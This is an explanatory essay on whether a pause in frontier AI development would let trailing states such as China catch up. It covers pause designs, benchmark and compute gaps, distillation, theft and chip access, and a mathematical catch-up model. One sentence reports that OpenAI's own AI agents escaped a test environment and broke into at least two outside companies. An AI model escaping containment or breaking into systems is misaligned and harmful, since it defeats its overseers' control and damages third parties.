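# Whether pausing frontier AI lets trailing states catch up, and whether that helps

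## What is a frontier pause, and whom does it bind?

A frontier pause is a halt in the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, for a set time or until some condition is met. The frontier means the best systems in existence at a given date, including unreleased ones. Developers train these systems by running enormous quantities of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips, and the model's abilities grow roughly with the amount of calculation, or compute, used. Few companies can afford this. The leading ones are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so people mostly discuss how a pause would affect the United States and China. Many other trailing states are much further behind, and a pause would affect them differently.

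The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released the GPT-4 language model earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research would continue, and the labs would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. The institute counts 31,810 signatures on the web version.

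No government imposed a moratorium, and OpenAI and its competitors kept training stronger models. By July 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

### Who was at the threshold

The 2023 call formally covered everyone, but a rule against going beyond GPT-4 changes the plans only of developers that could do so while the rule lasts. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the call "addresses a very small pool of actors". OpenAI had reached GPT-4's level, and perhaps one or two others were close enough to pass it within six months. Everyone else could have trained at full speed up to that level without breaking the pause.

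That freedom extended to companies in OpenAI's own country. *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (Reuters, 2023) described rivals rushing out products similar to ChatGPT. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the first signers included the chief executives of Stability AI and Conjecture, two AI companies that had nothing at GPT-4's level. They had a clear incentive to sign, though it would be unfair to infer that this was their motive. A threshold can weaken the leading company's position before it weakens the leading country's, because an American rival that draws level with OpenAI does not reduce the United States' lead over China.

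### Ceiling, freeze and pacing

People use "pause" for at least three designs, and they have quite different effects on the states behind.

A *ceiling* forbids systems above a stated capability or training size and leaves everyone below it free to advance. The 2023 call proposed a ceiling, which the Future of Life Institute suggested setting by training compute. Most researchers then considered compute a good proxy for a model's power. But better methods get more ability out of the same compute, so even the leader could improve somewhat while staying under the limit.

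A *freeze* stops every party where it stands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty with this aim, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and seek assurance that nobody, themselves included, was advancing AI capabilities. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this kind of deal mathematically. To keep the gap between two countries fixed, Gan has each country give up "capability-enhancing adoption" as well as its own capability research. A trailing state that ended its own research but kept absorbing the leader's methods would still be closing the gap.

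*Pacing* means running frontier research below full speed without stopping it. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) gives the example of capping the compute that labs spend on research while they continue to deploy AI. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, gives a more detailed version in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models stronger.

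An example with invented numbers shows how much these designs differ. On a common scale of capability, the leader is at 100 and gains 20 points a year, a second state is at 85 and gains 15, and a third is at 30 and gains 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that no state's speed depends on what the others do, although this is false.

| Design | Leader / second / third after one year | After three years | Who closes on the leader |
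|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 / 100 / 40 | 160 / 130 / 60 | Nobody |
| Ceiling at 100 | 100 / 100 / 40 | 100 / 100 / 60 | Both: the second state arrives after one year, the third after seven |
| Freeze | 100 / 85 / 30 | 100 / 85 / 30 | Nobody |
| Pacing, leader alone at half speed | 110 / 100 / 40 | 130 / 130 / 60 | The second state, which draws level after three years; the third stays 70 points back |
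| Pacing, everyone at half speed | 110 / 92.5 / 35 | 130 / 107.5 / 45 | Nobody; the gaps widen, at half the usual rate |

The ceiling is the only version in which the leader's level stays fixed while the other states advance at full speed, so any state that keeps making progress eventually reaches it. When the leader alone slows down, the second state catches up, at a level of 130, because it gains 15 points a year to the leader's 10. If the leader had slowed only to 15, the second state would have stayed 15 points behind permanently. Gan shows that, in general, a follower eventually overtakes a slowed leader only if the leader's pace drops below the speed of the follower's own research, and even then the leader may finish first.

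A rival company in the leader's own country, standing at 95 and gaining 20 points a year, would reach the ceiling in three months. The third state would fall further behind the second during the first year of the ceiling, from 55 points to 60, because the second state is gaining faster. After six months, the minimum pause that the 2023 signers asked for, the third state would have moved from 30 to 35. After five years it would reach 80. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has a pause of that length, in which the United States and China halt at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. So a ceiling that lets the second state catch up within a year may do very little for the third before it expires.

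The table also assumes that all three states have joined. If only the leader and the second state freeze, the third can keep advancing without having to stop at any set level.

### The entrenchment charge

The freeze row roughly matches what critics mean by entrenchment, the charge that safety limits lock in the advantage of the states already ahead. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, urged the leading labs to slow down. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua then made the charge plainly in China's state-run Global Times, saying that when you are ahead and staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

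A ceiling on frontier AI could let trailing states catch up, because it would stop the leader's progress from the first day and theirs only when they reached it. If it lasted long enough, they would all end up level. But a trailing state can only catch up this way if it can get the chips it needs, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. The ceiling would also prevent the trailing state from taking the lead while it lasted. Some influential people in China object to restrictions in principle. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of the country's national advisory committee on AI, telling a Hong Kong forum in December that "Development is paramount".

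The answer also fits badly with how supporters of the 2023 letter responded to worries about losing the lead. The Future of Life Institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. If that was right, six months would also have done little for fairness. A supporter of a ceiling cannot consistently promise Washington that nobody will catch up and Beijing that China will during the same pause.

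### Three ways to be behind

"Behind" can refer to a distance or to a time, and there are two different times.

The *capability gap* is the distance between the leader's best system and a trailing state's best on a common measure. In the example, it is 15 points for the second state and 70 for the third.

The *raw lead* is how long ago the leader was where the trailing state is now. If the leader is at 100 and has steadily gained 20 points a year, it passed 85 nine months ago and 30 three and a half years ago. Commentators who say China is a certain number of months behind usually mean the raw lead.

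*Catch-up time* is how long the trailing state would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. In the example, it is one year for the second state and seven for the third. This is the number needed to judge a ceiling, and the raw lead can be a poor guide to it. One reason is that trailing states may be slower than the leader, as they are in the example. Another is diffusion, the part of a trailing state's progress that comes from the leader's work through publication, copying or theft. A leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. The AI Futures Project accordingly puts the American raw lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States.

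The raw lead also grows during a pause, even if nobody advances. After a year-long freeze, the leader would have passed 85 twenty-one months ago instead of nine.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2023 most of the pressure for a pause came from outside the leading companies, but by the summer of 2026 it was coming from their own staff. On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprinted the text with 1,224 signatures, a little under half of them from Anthropic. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as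 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The 2026 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, by which they meant AI systems taking over the research that produces the next AI systems. They named no threshold or duration and, unlike the 2023 signers, who had told the labs to stop, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted the option of slowing later. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

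"Pace" was a deliberately loose word. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had also signed the 2023 letter, called it a weasel word and wanted the statement to refer to an option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this criticism but thought that many fewer people would have signed a statement that said "stop". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also found the term vague and proposed a definition under which "paced" automated research might still improve AI much faster than today's research does.

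This looseness leaves open how the trailing states would fare. If Washington slowed only American labs, the result would resemble the fourth row of the table, where the second state gains on the leader and the third does not. If the international effort succeeded and everyone slowed in proportion, nobody would catch up. The tools the signers asked for could equally well enforce a ceiling.

Each of these designs raises two questions. If the leader stopped or slowed, would the states behind it close the gap, and how quickly? And would it be good if they did?

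## How far behind are the trailing states, and how do they close the gap?

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. China is years behind in chips and data centres. Both figures describe the size of the American lead, not how long China would take to catch up.

### The gap in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Hard benchmarks are more informative about a model's general ability, and Epoch AI estimates each one's difficulty from other models' results. By this index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

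*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 for 2026 and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, at 158. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gap is roughly four months. American models have improved since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that outranked K3 when K3 came out. The gap has not narrowed steadily. Using Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts it at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 by November 2025.

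The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a longer lag, about eight months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as good. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

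DeepSeek V4 looked only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, according to CAISI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company's technical paper as admitting a longer lag, of three to six months. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. On a 2025 mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test but not to one they have never seen, and a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't show which is ahead.

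This is why the percentages in the press are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 was 3 points on the mathematics contest and 34 on PortBench. Stanford HAI also warns of growing questions about how reliable benchmarks are.

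Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In hacking tests by the British and American governments, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers also set 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 tasks.

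Private tests can also make the gap look too big. *How far behind are open models?* points out that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and that faulty hosting lowers scores. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

All these comparisons use models that were available to the public, or at least to the testers. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) notes that the July evaluations left out Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced a preview of that model in April. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have fewer chips to train them on.

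Informed observers still disagree about the size of the gap. *Kimi K3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, put it at perhaps three to five months after K3, down from six to nine. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, said at least four, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now", meaning that each holds more progress. Epoch AI's figures support this. In early 2026 the best models that anyone could download, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four months but by 8 ECI points, which the frontier, at 14 points a year, would take about seven months to gain. So the lead in months can shrink while the capability gap doesn't. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect. CFR suggests it might also grow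 because American companies now use their own AI to develop their next models faster.

The blogger gleech warns that almost everyone who comments on the gap between American and Chinese models has a motive. Some Americans talk up Chinese models to ward off regulation at home, others do so to win support for regulation abroad, and Chinese companies promote their own products. A lag of about six months seems a fair middle estimate for public models in 2026, with a longer lag on difficult tasks that developers couldn't prepare for.

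### The gap in compute

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. Colossus 2 would therefore equal nearly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

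China can't easily make up the difference, because Huawei's supply of fast memory limits how many AI chips it can build. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much. The gap between the US and China is smaller, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and China has other chipmakers and a stock of imported chips.

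The United States also has far more private AI investment than China, $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI figures cited by The Next Web. These figures leave out state funding. China has plenty of electricity, so it is mainly short of chips.

### Why months and years can both be right

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute developers used to train some of these models. The figures below are in units of a trillion trillion calculations, and the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

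| Model | Country | Released | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | China | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

xAI used about 100 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for V3, and Grok 3 scored only two points higher. Extra compute raises a model's ability, but with steeply diminishing returns, and a developer with good methods can make up for a lot of missing chips. A follower also wastes less compute on ideas that fail, because it knows that the target is reachable and roughly how the leader got there.

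A benchmark score also measures only one model. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can devote a large part of them to one training run and get a model that is only months behind, but it can't also match the leader in everything else. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that a lab with less compute struggles to train bigger models, run experiments and serve many users. The American lead in how many copies of a model can work at once is therefore probably much closer to the gap in chips than to the gap in test scores, which is why some analysts think compute is the lead that matters.

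### States other than China

Most other states are further behind in making models, although not necessarily in using them. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Medium 3, which scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. The best Chinese models were then at about 139, and the best American model, OpenAI's o3, was at 147. Britain is a special case because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, although an American company owns them.

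Many states have no developer near this level, but they can still download open-weight models. The developers of these models have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run them. In early 2026, a state with enough chips to run the best open-weight models was about four months behind the best closed models, even if it could not have trained a comparable model itself in a decade. Such states catch up mostly by getting access to models that others have made.

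### Own research and cheaper training

China owes much of its progress to its own research. Interconnects describes K3 as the product of a Chinese lab doing the known things well: data, algorithms, model design, tools and training environments. SCSP worries mainly about copying but also recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains. This work would continue if American labs halted. It might slow down, because Chinese researchers would no longer see which new ideas worked for the leader, but below the ceiling they would still know that the goal was achievable.

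Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less compute over time. Two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the compute to train and scored 11 points higher. That is a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year. The rate for a fixed level of ability must have been higher, since V3 was a much better model.

If the compute needed to train a given model falls 2.5-fold a year, a training run that needs 100 units today would need 40 after one year, 16 after two, 6.4 after three and about 1 after five. A state with a tenth of the compute for the leader's training run could therefore match today's frontier model in two and a half years without buying more chips, and a state with a hundredth could do so in five. For states far behind China, a five-year pause at the frontier could narrow the gap more than any plausible programme of chip buying.

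Two models are weak evidence of how fast costs fall, though, and DeepSeek's saving came partly from two years of other people's research. If American labs stopped looking for better methods, or stopped publishing them, costs would probably fall more slowly. But a ceiling on training compute would give the labs a strong reason to keep looking.

### Published methods and open weights

Most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. American companies publish less of their best work. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150 and was available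 only through OpenAI.

During a halt, the leader would have no new frontier methods to publish, but the trailing states could still learn from work already published and from each other. In the earlier example, the third state needed seven years to reach the ceiling on its own. If the second state got there in one year and published its model's weights, the third could use a model at the ceiling almost immediately, provided it had the chips to run it.

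Chinese companies may not keep giving their models away. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models (2026) describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the companies have begun to charge. Beijing might also be less willing to give away a model as strong as anyone's.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is a standard technique that companies use to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model by deception.

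According to allegations collected by SCSP, Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, which it accuses of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It links more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, over six weeks from April to June 2026, and attributes another 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Many Chinese users reach American models through "transfer stations", relay services that hide where a request comes from, but using one doesn't prove that a customer is distilling a model. SCSP notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about chip supply.

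The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic's counts of Chinese labs' exchanges with its models are poor evidence for this, because Anthropic is the accuser and the counts don't match the quality of the resulting models. Moonshot made K3 with about an eighth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest, made the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May. This comparison is rough, since the counts are minimums and cover different periods. SCSP itself accepts that benchmark scores can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering. Mowshowitz's judgement that K3 is "somewhat distilled" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

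K3's weakness at hacking is a clue to how it was trained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason. That would make sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a model can't be trained on answers that those safeguards block. UK AISI and CAISI switched the safeguards off when they tested the American models.

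If American companies stopped training stronger models but kept selling their existing ones, Chinese developers could keep using distillation to catch up, but only until they matched the best public model. If the leader had a better model that was still unreleased when the halt began, they would have to close the rest of the gap on their own.

### Theft

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would close the gap in one step, since it could run the model without paying to train it. Stolen methods, such as training code or notes on which experiments failed, would take longer to use but would help it build the next model too. Anthropic's allegations against the four companies are about outputs, which are much less valuable than weights or methods.

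A halt limits theft, as it does distillation, because trailing states can't steal a model that hasn't been built. But it also makes each theft more valuable, because a stolen model would stay at the frontier throughout a five-year halt instead of going out of date within months, as it does in a race. Unlike a distiller, a thief can also take a model that its developer never released.

### Imported, rented and smuggled chips

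A trailing state can also buy chips abroad, rent time on them in another country's data centres, or smuggle them in. Chinese developers want Western chips partly because the software for Chinese ones is buggy and poorly documented. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. When they can't get Western chips, they can turn to Chinese ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

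Legal chip imports could narrow the gap far more than smuggling or domestic production. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will produce for it in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

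A pause on frontier training would not stop any of this. Chinese factories would keep making chips, and American labs that could no longer train larger models might buy fewer from Nvidia, leaving it more to sell elsewhere. Whether China could buy those chips would depend on US export controls, which a pause would not by itself change.

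## How long would a paused leader stay ahead?

A simple rule is that a leader can pause for almost as long as its lead and still finish first. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a summary of a debate about pausing AI, calls this a "surgical pause". If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years away, the right length of pause seems to be 1.9999 years, which gives the West nearly two extra years to learn how to control the system and prepare for it. In theory, a single leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement.

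Alexander pointed out that the leader might not know when dangerous AI is near, or how large its lead is. If it pauses too early, it uses up its lead while its systems are still fairly harmless, and its safety researchers have only weaker models to experiment on. If it overestimates its lead, its rival finishes first. Supporters of the surgical pause wanted the leader to be very cautious about both, and Alexander took this as a reason not to start a six-month pause right away.

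The rule also assumes that the rival would keep advancing at the same speed after the leader paused. Alexander himself remarked that China had so far just copied American advances. If that was even partly true, an American pause would slow China down too, and the lead would last longer than the number of months America was ahead.

### Why a lead can outlast its length

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to erase a raw US lead of four to eight months. The project wrote in August 2026 that a year would let the United States slow down without China's agreement and speed up again if China was about to take the lead. An agreement with China could extend that time to several years and potentially decades.

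The estimate of one year is based on judgement rather than measurement. Gan's model shows the conditions under which it would be right.

Call the gap in capability *G*. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount *a* from its own research, and copying closes a fixed fraction *d* of the gap. So

follower's speed = *a* + *dG*

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. If it starts at *G*₀, then after *t* months it is

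*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) e^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*

and it reaches zero after

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *dG*₀/*a*

The number *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research on the day of the halt. It is 1 if copying supplies half of the follower's progress, and 4 if copying supplies four-fifths.

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. The leader was then also moving at *a* + *dG*₀, so its raw lead is *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

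catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

This ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises without limit as copying supplies more of the follower's progress.

Suppose the leader gains one point a month and is six points ahead, so its raw lead is six months. The follower also gains one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. In the first six months after the leader pauses, the follower closes 4.1 points of the gap. By then it has less left to copy and gains only 0.45 points a month, so the remaining 1.9 points take another six months. The follower catches up after about 12 months, twice the raw lead.

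The table gives the catch-up time, in months, for other raw leads and copying shares.

| Share of progress from copying | Raw lead of 4 months | Raw lead of 6 months | Raw lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

These formulas treat *a* and *d* as constant. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, gives much the same answers. With a six-month lead, catching up takes 9.1 months when 61% of progress comes from copying and 7.6 months when 41% does.

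### Where the 81% comes from

Gan's main example uses a copying share of 81%, which Gan inferred rather than measured. Gan took a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates and calculated the share that would make them consistent. Under the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a copying share of 94% if the raw lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight. The model shows how a six-month lead could last a year, but the 81% isn't evidence that it would, because Gan assumed the year to calculate it.

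Copying could well account for a high share of the follower's progress, because it includes published methods and borrowed ideas as well as distillation. But an 81% share implies that, at the same level of capability, the follower's own research would run at only 13% of the leader's speed, which in Gan's model corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for China, whose labs have made their own engineering gains. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a tenth of the leader's research compute would work at about a third of its speed. If that country was keeping pace six months behind, copying would account for about 68% of its progress, and it would catch up with a paused leader in about ten months.

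The answer depends even more on how copying would slow. Gan assumes that its speed would fall in proportion to the gap. If the follower could copy at its old speed until it caught up, it would need only six months in the example above. If copying ended on the day of the halt, it would need 30 months, because it would have to close six points at 0.2 a month. Distillation is probably more like the six-month case, because it would keep working until the follower matched the best public model. Published research would soon run out, so it is closer to the 30-month case. A year is a reasonable guess within this wide range.

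### A leader that slows down

A leader that slows without stopping keeps more of its lead than one that pauses. If it moves at speed *v*, the gap drifts towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*. The follower can overtake it only if this value is negative, which requires *v* to be less than *a*, the speed of the follower's own research.

In the example above, a leader at half speed gains 0.5 points a month and the follower's own research adds only 0.2, so the leader stays ahead. But the gap shrinks from six points to three within a year. Over the same year, the time the follower would need to catch up after a complete halt drops from 12 months to about eight, and it eventually settles near seven months. A leader that slowed to 0.1 points a month would lose its lead after about 16 months.

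A leader that has slowed for a year can't then stop for as long as it could have at the start, because slowing uses up its safety margin even while it is comfortably ahead.

The fuller version of the model runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader puts half its compute into research and finishes in 18 months. It needs to put in only about 0.86% to stay ahead indefinitely. At 0.5%, in a version where a quarter of the compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because Gan assumes the follower's own research is so weak, so the threshold depends on the doubtful 81% figure. A leader just above the threshold would also have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

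A leader that loses its lead during a halt can regain it. In one of Gan's cases, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still surpasses human scientists first, in month 39.6. Its compute doubles every six months during the halt, so it finishes less than four months after restarting. The follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. It is doubtful that this result should reassure anyone. It depends on the same weak follower, and many people in the debate that Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten feared this kind of sudden jump at the end of a pause, because gradual progress gives developers more chances to find and fix problems.

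### How long others took to match GPT-4

GPT-4 offers a rough historical test. According to Epoch AI, no model beat its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI kept working during that time, but the public score its rivals had to beat barely changed, much as if OpenAI had paused.

These are some of the scores that Epoch AI gives for models from that period.

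| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, United States | March 2023 | 0 | 125.8 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic, United States | July 2023 | 4 | 119.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan, China | September 2023 | 6 | 100.2 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | September 2023 | 6 | 111.1 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI, China | November 2023 | 8 | 117.3 |
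| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic, United States | February 2024 | 12 | 126.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek, China | May 2024 | 14 | 125.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | July 2024 | 16 | 128.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba, China | September 2024 | 18 | 129.3 |

An American rival took almost a year to match GPT-4, and a Chinese rival took 14 months. Both scored close to GPT-4. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal, and its uncertainty range for each of these models is at least ten points wide. Alibaba's lead over GPT-4 in September 2024 was clearer, though still within that uncertainty. DeepSeek used about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, while Mistral used about as much as OpenAI had.

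Chinese companies claimed to have matched GPT-4 at different times. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said his company's model had caught up, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). But the following spring, GPT-4 and Claude 3 still led in several areas of a ranking led by Tsinghua University in Beijing, the South China Morning Post reported. The researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese and leading foreign models in writing code and operating in real-world environments. In June 2024, the Chinese company iFlytek said its Spark 4.0 model had reached GPT-4's level, although TechNode (2024) noted that it lagged in coding. The independent evidence fits Epoch AI's date of May 2024 much better than Baidu's claim.

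The Chinese scores also rose in roughly the way Gan's model predicts. In early September 2023 the best Chinese model in the table was about 26 points behind GPT-4. Two months later, Yi-34B was 8.5 points behind. Closing the remaining gap took another six months. Copying could explain the slowdown, since the follower would have had less left to copy as it caught up. But a few uncertain scores are weak evidence, and Chinese models that Epoch AI hasn't scored may have been better than the ones in the table. The last few points may also have been harder to gain.

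China caught up with GPT-5 faster than it had with GPT-4. In April 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5 had eight months earlier. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, had expected GPT-5 to widen the gap, possibly to more than a year. American companies kept releasing stronger models during those eight months, and Chinese labs could learn from each one, whereas GPT-4 had not improved. Chinese labs had also become much stronger since 2023. These two comparisons aren't enough to tell which factor mattered more.

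Not every trailing state kept pace with China. In September 2023 the Emirati Falcon-180B scored higher than Baichuan's model. The next model from Falcon's developer in Epoch AI's data, a much smaller one released in May 2024, scored only 107.8. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 that same month. A paused leader gives a trailing state time to catch up, but the state also needs a developer that keeps investing.

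### What a six-month halt in 2023 would have changed

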